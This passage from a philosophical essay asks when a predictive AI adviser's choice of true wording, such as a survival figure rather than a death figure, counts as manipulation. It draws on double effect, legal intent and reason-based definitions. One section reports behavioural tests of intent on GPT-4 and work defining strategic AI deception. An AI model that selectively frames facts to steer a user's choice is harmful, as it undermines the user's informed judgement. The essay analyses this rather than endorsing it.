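| Silence | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

As things stand, A is best for both advisers. If Mara is certain to have the operation whatever anyone says, the partisan adviser does better by saying nothing, so this adviser said A to get her into surgery. The hurried adviser still prefers A, and therefore didn't intend the operation. If Mara is instead certain to hear a correct figure from someone else, silence becomes worth 10 points to the hurried adviser, so this adviser intended her to hear a figure.

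The result depends on which alternatives we consider. The partisan adviser prefers A to the full briefing (D), but both lead to the operation, so guaranteeing it leaves D at 4 points. The adviser said A to get Mara into surgery if the alternative was silence, but to save time if the alternative was D. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar example about a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if he would otherwise have been unemployed, but only to impress her if he would otherwise have taken another job with the same pay.

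The test identifies an aim, but we still need one of the philosophers' definitions to decide whether that aim makes the influence manipulative. An adviser who briefs Mara fully and carefully, hoping she will choose surgery, also intends the operation. The partisan adviser looks worse on Baron's view for skipping the briefing to save a few minutes.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law and reaches a different verdict on the hurried adviser. Under his definition, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. The aim can be "implicit", which requires only that some alternative was foreseeably less likely to produce the result. The hurried adviser foresaw that saying B would lead Mara to take the drug, so by this definition the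 adviser intended the operation by saying A. By the same reasoning, the adviser would have intended Mara to take the drug if the adviser had said B.

This brings back the argument that a predicting speaker can't avoid steering, since any speaker whose options lead to different choices would intend whichever choice resulted. Ashton defends the implicit aim as a reflection of what courts do. If a man points a gun that he knows to be loaded at someone's head and fires, a jury can reasonably infer that he meant harm. That makes it a sensible rule of evidence for shootings, where innocent explanations are rare. It's a poor guide to a choice between two accurate sentences, where they are common. (Criminal law also sometimes treats almost certain side effects as intended, which Ward and colleagues deliberately do not.)

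### Reading the aims of a model

A speaker's aims are hard to establish even when the speaker is human. Noggle points out that if Smith makes Jones angry, we can't tell whether this is manipulation without knowing how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have. Noggle concludes that societies should discourage manipulation mainly by teaching people to feel guilty about it, because blame and punishment would so often be misdirected. We can't count on this approach working with a language model.

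Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of their test, which doesn't require access to the system's beliefs or utilities. A tester makes an outcome certain and sees whether the system changes what it does. They tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user said that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that, in its first answer, GPT-4 was trying to get him to seek help.

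The test worked less well in another trial. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives, because it stopped helping once he already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest two better explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have known all along, and the added sentence may have made avoiding harm weigh more heavily than being helpful. Under either explanation, the added sentence affected more than the outcome it was meant to guarantee.

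The behavioural test can also miss a real intention. Ward and colleagues prove that it agrees with the utility-based definition if the system always makes the best choice, however its circumstances change, and departs from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so. Without the second condition, the test and the definition can disagree. If the partisan adviser had no reason to avoid talking, saying A would be exactly as good as silence once the operation was certain. The adviser might then keep saying A, and a tester would wrongly conclude that the adviser had not been aiming for the operation.

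These are good reasons not to trust a single trial, but aims can still be known. A tester can reset the same model to the start of the same conversation hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a human adviser. The tester could make Mara's operation certain in several ways, for example by saying that she has signed the consent form or that her surgeon has already decided. If the model drops A in every version, the result is less likely to be an accident of the wording.

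Researchers can also look for intent inside the system itself. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told a jury that they could not take the top off a man's head to see his intent, and replies that algorithms can be "peered into". He admits that some learning systems never explicitly predict the results of their actions, so there may be no forecast to find. Berger's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* gives researchers a broader target, counting any internal state as a "generalised" belief or desire if it plays the right part in guiding behaviour. Strategic deception, on this definition, must result from such states. Researchers then know what to look for, though they still need a way to find it in a large model.

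### Speakers who are sincere and wrong

Suppose an adviser has misread the research and believes that a credence of 0.80 is right. This adviser says A to give Mara an accurate view, and she ends up with the same credence the partisan adviser would have given her. This is not manipulation under Noggle's 1996 definition.

Noggle accepts results of this kind. He argues that a racist who stirs up racial fears he sincerely thinks are justified isn't manipulating anyone, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying. The racist's conduct may even be worse than manipulation by someone who only pretends to share his views, but it is wrong for a different reason.

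Jason Hanna instead uses objective norms, so that what matters is whether the belief or reason is actually faulty. The mistaken adviser could then be a manipulator. But so could anyone who passes on what he wrongly takes to be true and relevant, while a liar who happened to say something true might not be. Noggle finds both results hard to accept, and the comparison with lying supports him. Mara needs protection from bad medical advice as well as from manipulation, but one concept doesn't have to cover both. She needs protection from bad advice even more when the speaker can predict her, because he may know precisely how to convince her and still be wrong about surgery.

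Baron's view covers some of these cases. An adviser who wants Mara to have the operation and has never bothered to check the research is arguably reckless about how to persuade her, even if the advice is sincere.

### One aim under two descriptions

An aim-based definition seems to let people pick whichever verdict they like if the same aim fits both a flattering description and a sinister one. The partisan adviser could claim to be helping Mara understand how good the operation is, and an unfriendly critic could say that a science teacher gets children to believe that the earth goes round the sun.

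The two descriptions can be distinguished by what the speaker would do if the evidence changed. Suppose a new trial shows that the drug is better for patients like Mara. An adviser who wants her to understand her options will try to make her less confident in surgery, while one who just wants her to have the operation will keep saying A. The teacher would likewise change the lesson if astronomers turned out to be wrong. Trying to get someone to believe something is therefore not suspicious in itself, but it becomes so when the speaker would try just as hard if the belief were false.

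Some redescriptions are harder to deal with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. Whoever diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the man's death if we model them as separate events, but intends the death too if we model them as a single event. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single-event model is appropriate when the person diverting the trolley can't even imagine hitting the man without killing him.

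The same choice arises for the partisan adviser, who thinks the evidence supports 0.60 and uses A to raise Mara's credence to 0.80. If her credence is a single variable, the adviser intends the 0.80, and with it her overconfidence. But Mara will choose surgery at any credence above 0.5. If we treat "above 0.5" and "above what the evidence supports" as separate facts, the adviser needs only the first, and her overconfidence is a side effect of choosing the quickest wording. Separating the facts seems better, because the adviser can imagine the first without the second. The full briefing would leave Mara at 0.60, and she would still choose surgery. This adviser isn't manipulating Mara on Noggle's 1996 definition, but probably is on Baron's, having wanted the surgery and not cared what the shortcut did to her judgement.

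## Foreseen and intended changes of belief

The partisan adviser can say that Mara's overconfidence was only a side effect. Philosophers have argued about this kind of defence for centuries, mostly in cases of killing, under the doctrine of double effect. According to the doctrine, causing a harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible even where causing the same harm as an end or a means would be wrong.

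The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who thought that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more violence than he needs. In 1949 Joseph Mangan set out four conditions that an act with a good and a bad effect has to meet:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and doesn't intend the bad one.
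3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The usual illustration is a pair of bombers. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces a version by the philosopher Michael Bratman. Terror Bomber bombs a school to kill the children inside and so terrorise the enemy population. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that he will also destroy the school next door. He has worried a lot about the children but decided that the military gain outweighs their deaths. Both men expect to kill the children and to help the war effort by the same amount. Only Terror Bomber needs the deaths for his plan to work, so he fails the second and third conditions. Delaney points out in *The Doctrine of Double Effect* that feeling bad about the deaths would not make his act permissible, because judging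 a man's character is different from judging what he does.

The doctrine of double effect doesn't excuse every side effect. A doctor couldn't justify treating kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that she only meant to relieve the pain. The political philosopher Michael Walzer adds that people who cause harm as a side effect must be willing to take extra risks, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce that harm.

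### How intending differs from expecting

According to Bratman, someone who intends a result has to work out how to bring it about, can't consistently adopt another plan that would prevent it, and usually tries to make it happen. Terror Bomber has to find out when the school will be full. He has to reject an otherwise useful troop movement if it would make the enemy evacuate the children. If he hears on the way that the children have moved to another building, he changes course. Strategic Bomber does none of this, and he would be glad if someone evacuated the school.

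*Contrastive Intentions* applies these marks to a man, Ben, who foresees that he will kill a family but is under no pressure to find a way of killing them. It also gives reasons for thinking that Ben does intend to kill them. One of these reasons starts from the "simple view" that people intend whatever they do intentionally.

The same marks apply to changes of belief. In his *Lectures on Ethics*, Immanuel Kant describes a man who packs his luggage so that people will think he is leaving on a journey, and they do. Kant says the man hasn't lied, because he never undertook to tell anyone what was on his mind and nobody had a right to demand it. But he may still have deceived them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains that a person can deceive without making a statement, for example by packing a bag to catch a thief.

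Suppose a second man packs because decorators are coming and he has to empty his wardrobe. He knows the neighbours will think he is going away. Both men foresee and cause this false belief, but only Kant's man intends it. Kant's man therefore has to pack when the neighbours are looking, and he has a reason to pack again if they miss it. He also can't tell the milkman to call as usual if they might hear. The second man can pack at any hour and tell the milkman whatever he likes.

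### True statements that the speaker knows will mislead

Speakers can also foresee that someone will misunderstand a true statement. In an example from the encyclopedia entry on lying, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks of C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that Steffi has misled Paul without deceiving him, because they think deception has to be intentional.

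Now suppose Steffi knows that Paul will misunderstand the sentence, and says it anyway because those are the words on the poster. Like Strategic Bomber, she foresees a bad result. But his plan succeeds even though the children die, whereas a plan to tell Paul what the talk is about fails if he misunderstands her, and she knows that he will. The philosopher Don Fallis suggests that people can't intend to do something they don't expect to succeed at. If he is right, Steffi can't be trying to inform Paul with that sentence. She may want to end the conversation, or to be able to say later that she told him, but these are poor reasons to leave him with a false belief when she could correct it by adding the word "David".

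A speaker with perfect foresight can't claim ignorance of how their words will affect the listener, and some other innocent explanations are ruled out too. An ordinary speaker might say something misleading in a sincere attempt to explain. If a speaker with perfect foresight says the same thing, they know it won't explain anything to this listener, so they must have another reason for saying it.

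Sometimes that reason is good. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Pavel truthfully tells the distrustful Trofim that he is going to Pinsk, so that Trofim will think he is going to Minsk. This double bluff is deception by means of the truth. But suppose Pavel wants Trofim to know where he is going, and foresees that Trofim will disbelieve whatever he says. Then he can give Trofim a true belief only by lying. If he says "Pinsk" because he won't lie, he hasn't deceived Trofim in the way the bluffer has, although Trofim hears the same word and ends up with the same false belief. If Trofim began to trust him, the honest Pavel would still say "Pinsk", whereas the bluffer would switch to "Minsk".

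### Counting everything foreseen as intended

Some philosophers and courts hold that a person who foresees a result with certainty also intends it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, proposes that "intention" should cover all the consequences someone foresees as certain or probable. He argues that people can't escape responsibility for a bad consequence they foresaw by saying they didn't want it.

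English murder law has a narrower rule, which the House of Lords confirmed in *R v Woollin* (1998). A man had lost his temper and killed his three-month-old son by throwing him onto a hard surface. The prosecution accepted that he hadn't wanted to injure the child seriously, but the trial judge told the jury they could still convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords held that this direction was too broad and substituted a conviction for manslaughter. They approved an earlier test, under which, in Lord Steyn's words, "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result".

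The rule is narrow for people because they are seldom virtually certain of anything, especially when angry, but it would be extremely broad for a speaker who can predict the listener. As under Ashton's definition, Mara's adviser would count as intending whichever treatment she chose, while a doctor who used the same words with only a rough idea of their effect would count as intending neither. A speaker whose predictions improved would therefore count as intending more, even if the speaker still wanted the same things.

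Lord Steyn didn't propose the rule for every purpose. He said that "intent" needn't mean the same thing throughout criminal law, and that he was concerned with murder. A murder trial also starts from a death, so the jury only has to consider whether the defendant intended one kind of grave harm. Someone looking for manipulation has to consider every change in the listener's beliefs, most of which are harmless and many of which are good. (Legislators can also avoid the issue by dispensing with intent, as the European Union did when it wrote a ban on manipulative AI techniques that covers their effect as well as their objective.)

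Sidgwick gives a good reason to hold speakers responsible for what they foresee. But a person can be responsible for something without having intended it, as a careless driver is for a crash. Sidgwick can also still distinguish the two bombers, because he separates intention from motive. A man who commits perjury to save a parent's life, for example, has a wrong intention and a good motive. Sidgwick could say that the partisan adviser and the hurried adviser both intend the operation but have different motives. To that extent, he and Bratman disagree about how to use the word "intend".

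In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Jeremy Bentham distinguishes two kinds of intention. A consequence is directly intentional if the prospect of it helped cause the person to act. It is obliquely intentional if the person thought it likely but the prospect of it did not help cause the act. Bentham's example is the death of King William II, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot while hunting. If Tyrrel was aiming at a stag and saw that he was just as likely to hit the king, but shot anyway, he killed the king with oblique intention. If he shot the king in order to rob him, the intention was direct, even though he wanted the death only as a means.

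In these terms, the partisan adviser directly intends Mara's operation and the hurried adviser obliquely intends it. A speaker who predicts better has more oblique intentions, because they foresee more consequences, but better prediction doesn't turn oblique intentions into direct ones.

In *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, the legal philosopher Antony Duff distinguishes intended effects from merely foreseen ones by asking whether the action would have failed if the effect hadn't occurred. Someone may be sure that her action will cause a death, but she doesn't intend the death if the action would still have succeeded had nobody died. If Mara had unexpectedly chosen the drug after hearing A, the partisan adviser would have failed, but the hurried adviser would have succeeded, having only tried to give her a correct figure.

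According to one argument against this view, a careful speaker compares whole packages of effects. The package for A includes a correct figure, a short conversation, a credence of 0.80 and an operation. If the adviser decides on the package, and people intend what they decide on, then the adviser intends all of it. In *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, Rozeboom discusses two replies. Gilbert Harman and Stewart Goetz deny that people decide on whole packages. Bratman accepts that they do, but denies that they intend everything they decide on. Rozeboom thinks the first reply gives up too much, because a decision is supposed to be the conclusion of the deliberation that led to it, and he defends a version of the second.

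Bratman's answer also fits better with the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine's fourth condition requires a speaker to weigh the bad effects before speaking. If weighing an effect made it intended, a speaker who tried to meet the fourth condition would break the second.

### Believing something false and being misled

The distinction between means and side effects has a weakness, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a terror bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over. If he intends only that, then their deaths are a side effect, and the doctrine doesn't condemn him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found a clear solution.

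A dishonest speaker could use the same trick. Suppose a man selling a house tells the buyer that the roof is sound, although he knows it is rotten. He needs her to believe him, but he would be glad if the roof really were sound. So he might say that he intended her to have the belief and merely foresaw that it would be false, and by that reasoning hardly any liar intends to mislead anyone.

The traditional definition of deception avoids the difficulty. The encyclopedia's entry on lying gives it as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The deceiver must intend the listener to have the belief, but only has to know that it is false. Thomas Carson's definition asks for even less, since the deceiver need only lack the belief that it is true. The seller therefore deceives the buyer, however finely he divides up his intentions. (The man who packs his bag to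 catch a thief doesn't even have the seller's excuse. He needs to be at home while the thief thinks he is away, so the belief has to be false for the plan to work.)

The same approach works for credences. Suppose the evidence supported a credence of only 0.40 that the operation was better for Mara. An adviser who said A to raise her credence above 0.5 would then be aiming for a credence they knew was too high, so they couldn't call her overconfidence a side effect. The partisan adviser's defence is stronger in the original case, where the evidence supports 0.60, but the fourth condition must still be met.

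Warren Quinn proposed replacing the distinction between intended and foreseen harm with one between direct and indirect agency. Roughly, an agent harms someone directly if he deliberately involves her in something because her involvement serves his purpose, and that involvement harms her, whether or not he intended the harm. Suppose hearing A makes Mara so confident that she arranges no help at home and has a miserable recovery. The partisan adviser needed her to choose surgery, and the way he got her to choose it harmed her. Quinn would ask for a stronger justification from this adviser than from the hurried one, who didn't need her to choose anything.

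But an adviser who persuades Mara with a full and fair briefing also needs her to choose surgery, and that choice too may end badly for her. Quinn's distinction explains why it matters that a speaker is using the listener's choice for their own purpose, but it doesn't separate manipulating her from persuading her.

Onlookers may not be reliable judges of these cases. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The entry on double effect illustrates this with someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill a workman. Readers may feel that he intended the death if he was saving a rare wildflower, but not if he was saving five people, although the death is no more useful to him in one case than in the other. Similarly, people who dislike an adviser's hospital may be too quick to say that the adviser meant to make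 Mara overconfident.

### Acting because of an effect without intending it

Frances Kamm argues that there is a third possibility between intending an effect and merely foreseeing it. In her example, a host wants to give a party so that everyone will have fun, but won't if she has to clean up alone. She expects her friends to feel indebted and help. She gives the party because they will feel indebted, in the sense that she wouldn't give it otherwise. But she doesn't give it in order to make them feel indebted, and she needn't do anything extra to produce that feeling.

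An adviser could be in the same position. Suppose the adviser wants Mara to know the survival figure, but won't mention it if it would leave her too frightened to drive home safely. The adviser foresees that A will make her overconfident, and that this will keep her calm. So the adviser says A because it will make her overconfident, but says it only in order to inform her.

Two hypothetical changes distinguish the three attitudes, assuming that speaking takes a little effort and the speaker has no other wording available. In the first, the effect is guaranteed whatever the speaker says, as in the formal test of machine intention. In the second, the wording no longer produces the effect.

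| The adviser's attitude to Mara's overconfidence | If she will be overconfident anyway | If A won't make her overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Says A in order to produce it | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| Says A because of it, in Kamm's sense | Says A | Stays silent |
| Merely foresees it | Says A | Says A |

Bentham would presumably count the second adviser as directly intending Mara's overconfidence, because the prospect of it was a link in the chain that led to A. On Kamm's view, the adviser doesn't intend it. The middle case matters because a speaker who can predict the listener can make any number of effects into conditions for speaking. An adviser who told patients only facts that would leave them feeling confident might never aim at their confidence, yet the prospect of it would determine everything they heard.

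### Whether intentions settle what a speaker may do

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that permissibility doesn't depend on intentions at all. She imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a place that has both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. It would be very odd to tell him that it depends on his intentions. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the likely results, which he won't learn by examining his own mind. T. M. Scanlon developed a similar view in 2008, that a bad intention can show what was wrong with how someone decided to act but doesn't usually make an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

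This seems right about the adviser who gives Mara the full briefing only because the operation will earn the hospital money. Nobody would tell that adviser to withhold the briefing. Sidgwick makes a similar point about a man who maliciously prosecutes someone he believes to be guilty. If prosecuting is clearly his duty, and nobody else can do it as properly, it would be absurd to say he should refrain because he can't get rid of his malice.

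Sidgwick also doubts that people can choose which of two desires to act on unless the desires would lead to different acts. The malicious prosecutor, for example, can refuse to take unfair advantage of his enemy or to insult him. An adviser who hopes that Mara will have surgery may be unable to give her the briefing without acting partly on that hope. But the adviser can still refuse to say A instead of D when the only reason to say A is to make surgery more certain.

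Thomson's example is also more convincing for bombing than for conversation. The children at the hospital aren't relying on the pilot's reasons, but Mara is relying on her adviser's, because she assumes the adviser chose the words to help her understand. If the adviser chose them to get her to have surgery, she is wrong, and she might have listened differently had she known. Scanlon himself allows for exceptions of roughly this kind, where people are entitled to expect someone to act for certain reasons.

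Even if Thomson and Scanlon were right without exception, aim-based definitions could still be correct, because they only have to identify manipulation. But an adviser couldn't then decide what to say just by checking their own intentions.

### What would justify saying B

Suppose the adviser gives Mara only the figure for deaths (B), knowing that she will then take the drug, although a full briefing would lead her to choose the operation. If the adviser has no wish for her to take the drug, B meets the first three conditions, because it is a true statement and her choosing the drug is neither the adviser's goal nor a means to that goal. The remaining question is whether there is a serious enough reason to allow her choice.

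Peter Cataldo reports that the Catholic tradition considers how bad the effect is, how much it depends on the act, how closely it follows the act, how certain it is and how strong the duty to prevent it is. Nearly all of these count against Mara's adviser. Mara is choosing a treatment for a serious illness, B determines which one she gets, and the adviser is certain of this and has a professional duty to help her. An ordinary doctor could say that he didn't know how she would respond.

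It isn't enough that the adviser's notes happen to list deaths, or that there is time for only one sentence, since A is just as short. B would leave Mara's credence slightly closer to where a full briefing would put it (0.15 away, compared with 0.20 for A), but only A would lead her to the treatment she would choose after the briefing.

A better reason for B would be that Mara asked how many patients die. Even then, the adviser could answer her and briefly add that 90 survive. The case for B is strongest if she has said she wants only that number. The adviser should probably warn her that a single figure can give the wrong impression and offer to say more. If she still refuses, respect for her choice about what to hear could justify B, even though the adviser knows what effect it will have.

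D needs no such justification. The doctrine of double effect restricts only harmful effects, and coming to understand one's options is not a harm. An adviser can foresee, and even intend, every change the briefing will make to Mara's beliefs without needing an excuse.

The harder a bad effect is to avoid, the easier it is to believe that the speaker merely put up with it. A speaker who can predict the listener and has many wordings to choose from can often avoid it with almost no effort. If such a speaker keeps producing the same bad effect, we have reason to suspect that they want it, though they may just have a bad habit. To distinguish the two, an investigator could compare how an adviser describes different treatments. An adviser who quotes survival figures out of habit will quote them for both surgery and the drug, whereas one who wants patients to have surgery will tend to quote survival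 for surgery and deaths for the drug. If an adviser chose between two equally quick wordings by tossing a coin, 20 choices in a row would all favour surgery only about once in a million times.

Mara can't make this comparison, because she hears one sentence from one adviser.

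## Definitions by the bypassing of reason

Mara can't observe her adviser's intentions, but she can pay some attention to how the adviser's words affect her. Method-based definitions also concern those effects. Most are based on the idea that manipulation bypasses or damages a person's reasoning. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, calls this the dominant view among philosophers and argues that it is false. He uses "reasoning" to mean the abilities people use to revise beliefs logically, judge options by their own values, respond to new information and act on their conclusions.

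### Influence that skips reasoning altogether

On the strictest version, a manipulator doesn't engage the target's rational abilities at all. The standard example is subliminal advertising as commonly imagined, where viewers see "Drink Coke" too briefly to notice and then buy a Coke without thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate how well this works. Gorin borrows a more extreme example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. A dean wants an academic, Beth, to work harder, so he hires psychologists to brainwash her into being industrious and to remove whatever values were holding her back.

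Hardly any ordinary manipulation bypasses deliberation this completely. A guilt trip works only if its target understands what she is supposed to feel guilty about, and flattery only if its target understands the compliment. The encyclopedia lists ten everyday tactics, including nagging, exaggeration and emotional blackmail, and concludes that none of them does.

Gorin's Election case shows that a manipulator may even depend on the listener's reasoning. Jones is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He keeps quoting Scripture in his speeches, although he is very sceptical about God and the Bible. He expects his audience to infer that he is like them and to treat that as a reason to vote for him. If he thought they couldn't make that inference, he would have no reason to quote Scripture.

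Perhaps Jones damages the voters' reasoning instead of bypassing it. Some manipulators clearly do that, such as the officials Gorin describes who frighten the public before proposing a security law, so that people give too much weight to safety when they think about it. But in another of his cases, which is very close to Mara's, the manipulator interferes less directly. Dr Rasmussin thinks an expensive treatment would be futile for Ms Jackson, who is 90 and insists on having it. He has already decided not to provide it, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying why. So he tells her, truthfully, that 10 per cent of patients don't survive it, instead of saying that 90 per cent do, and she decides it is too risky.

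Dr Rasmussin exploited a weakness Ms Jackson already had, without triggering a compulsion or frightening her so badly that she couldn't reason. A definition that requires active interference with reasoning would not count this as manipulation. Nor would it count an adviser saying B to get Mara to take the drug.

### Hidden influence

In another version, manipulation bypasses a person's awareness. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in their work on online manipulation, define it as "hidden influence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their explanation that the target isn't conscious of how someone is influencing her and couldn't easily become conscious of it. This definition fits Ms Jackson, who doesn't know that the other figure would have left her as keen on the treatment as before. It also helps explain why people object to manipulation, since nobody can critically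 examine an influence they haven't noticed.

Plenty of manipulation is open. A teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding anything, and neither are friends who press someone to smoke. Klenk discusses another of Gorin's examples, in which a recovering alcoholic is competing with a colleague for promotion. The colleague drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk. He makes no secret of wanting her to relapse and lose the promotion.

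Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that a person who sees an influence can take it into account like anything else. If she can't resist it, it is closer to coercion, and if she can but gives in, she has acted on a bad reason. But people can't always discount an influence they notice. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in online advertising who hasn't planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and does her best to ignore them, but she still begins to have doubts.

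Radim Belohrad suggests that manipulators always hide their intentions. That would cover Jones, who hides his scepticism, but not the teenager, whose parents know that the nagging is about the phone.

Klenk also objects that hidden-influence definitions make too much depend on the victim. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell a buyer a more expensive model by asking what her colleagues will think when they see her in it. If she sees through this, then according to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, he hasn't manipulated her. Klenk thinks whether an act is manipulative should depend on what the salesman does, and he worries that the definition encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. The definition could also count attempts at hidden influence, and Klenk admits that this would meet much of the objection. It wouldn't help with Zaire or the teenager, because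 nobody is trying to hide those influences.

For a predicting speaker, the definition may cover too much. Mara can't easily discover that B would have left her with a credence of 0.45. If knowing how someone is influencing her includes knowing what the other wordings would have done, then every option is a hidden influence, even the full briefing. That brings back the claim that a predicting speaker can't avoid manipulating, except perhaps by revealing the forecasts. A defender should therefore say that Mara only needs to understand how the words she actually hears are influencing her. On that reading the briefing is not a hidden influence, because she knows that the facts are changing her mind. A still is, even when the hurried adviser says it, unless the definition also requires the adviser to intend to hide the influence.

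### Influence that doesn't work through reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The encyclopedia discusses a definition based on this, in which manipulation means introducing non-rational influences into someone's deliberation. The person no longer has to be unaware of these influences, so the definition can include Zaire's adverts and the teenager's nagging.

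The definition also includes many acts that seem harmless, such as dressing well for an interview or showing graphic pictures of diseased lungs to smokers who already know the facts. We could avoid this by counting some emotional appeals as rational, since fear is a sensible response to lung cancer. But then we would need to decide which emotional appeals are rational, which is nearly the same problem as deciding which are manipulative.

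Everything a predicting speaker says has an order, a length and a tone, and these can affect a listener without giving her a reason for anything. The speaker may know how large the effect is, while an ordinary doctor could only guess. For example, if Mara's gap of 0.35 between A and B comes from the wording itself, all of it is non-rational. The definition doesn't specify how much non-rational influence is too much, and the adviser can't always eliminate it, since even in C one of the figures has to come first.

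### Influence that fails to track reasons

In later work quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gorin defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". An influence tracks reasons if it varies with them, as a thermometer's reading varies with the temperature. The pictures on cigarette packets pass this test if health officials would remove them on learning that smoking was safe. Nagging usually fails it, because a teenager can nag just as effectively for something he has no good reason to have. Jones's quotations also fail, because he would go on using them no matter how little he had in common with the voters.

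This is an improvement on the other versions, because it can include open manipulation without including every appeal to emotion. Massimo Renzo's related account also covers getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. The main problem the encyclopedia raises is that there are many kinds of reasons, and it isn't clear which ones the influence has to track. This matters in Dr Rasmussin's case, because Ms Jackson believes that nothing that might improve her health is futile. She therefore has good reason to insist on the treatment by her own values, but not by the doctor's, which include the needs of younger patients. In Mara's case, it seems best to count the evidence about which treatment would serve her own goals, since she is the one who has to live with the result.

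Gorin thinks that people can manipulate others even with good reasons and sound arguments. In one of his examples, someone plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months' time. To win the friend's trust, he spends those months giving sensible advice, making sound arguments and saying things that are easy to verify. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks he was manipulating the friend throughout. But perhaps he was only preparing to manipulate the friend, just as someone who studies a house he plans to burgle, but moves abroad first, has only prepared for a burglary.

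Gorin's other example is Green, a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming. She finds out which policies are popular, argues well for them and wins. She then pursues strict limits on emissions, which most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies may have been the right ones. Even so, the voters didn't know her main reason for wanting power, which was highly relevant to their choice. The example shows that good arguments don't rule out manipulation, but much of what makes Green manipulative seems to be what she left out.

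### Choosing among sound arguments

A promise to use only true premises and valid arguments restricts a predicting speaker less than it seems to. If ten facts bear on Mara's decision, there are 9,864,101 ways to choose some of them and put them in order, counting silence as one. A speaker who could foresee the effect of each would probably find some that led Mara to choose surgery and others that led her to choose the drug. The order could matter because Mara interprets later facts in light of earlier ones, or because she stops listening once she has made up her mind.

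Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, discusses speakers who argue soundly but leave something out. In one example, Anna tries to persuade Bob of her strongly pro-choice view of abortion. She believes her arguments, but she leaves out some facts about fetal development because she expects him to draw the wrong conclusion from them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and thinks it is normally wrong, because Anna is deciding for Bob what he should make of the evidence. He also points out that Bob's new belief will be fragile, since Bob may come across the missing facts later.

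An omission isn't rational manipulation if the listener has a compelling reason to expect it. Jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them, and customers know that a salesperson's job is to sell. The case of doctors is less clear, because a patient can expect a doctor to concentrate on the science but, since doctors need informed consent, may also expect to hear about anything she would find relevant. Mara has no reason to expect her adviser to keep quiet about deaths.

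Breakey doesn't object to speakers who merely give some evidence more prominence, since time is limited and people reasonably start with what they consider most important. That is fair to human speakers, who seldom know how the order will affect the listener. But if a speaker can predict that Mara will have decided after eight sentences, putting a fact ninth has practically the same effect as leaving it out. This is much like deliberately burying a fact in the small print, which Breakey does object to.

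The reasons-tracking definition can be applied even when every argument is sound. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), describes a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must say only true things but can leave some out. He mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. Each fact he mentions is real evidence, but by choosing which facts to mention, he seems able to make the listener believe whatever he likes. One commenter replied that a listener who knows about the arguer should start from different expectations.

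A companion essay, *The Bottom Line*, explains what is wrong with the arguer's selection. Once he has written his conclusion at the bottom of the page, the arguments he adds above it can't make it match what is in the box any better. Similarly, each fact a speaker mentions may track the reasons, but the selection doesn't if the speaker would have chosen facts to support the same conclusion whatever the reasons supported. This is close to the indifference to reasons by which Klenk defines manipulation.

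In Mara's case, suppose a new study finds that only 70 of 100 patients are alive five years after the operation, so the drug is now the better choice for her. The table compares the effects of the adviser's options before and after the study, again with invented numbers.

| Option | Credence in the operation now | Choice now | Credence after the new study | Choice after the new study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
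| A (survival figure) | 0.80 | Operation | 0.55 | Operation |
| B (figure for deaths) | 0.45 | Drug | 0.25 | Drug |
| C (both figures, survival first) | 0.65 | Operation | 0.42 | Drug |
| D (full briefing) | 0.60 | Operation | 0.40 | Drug |

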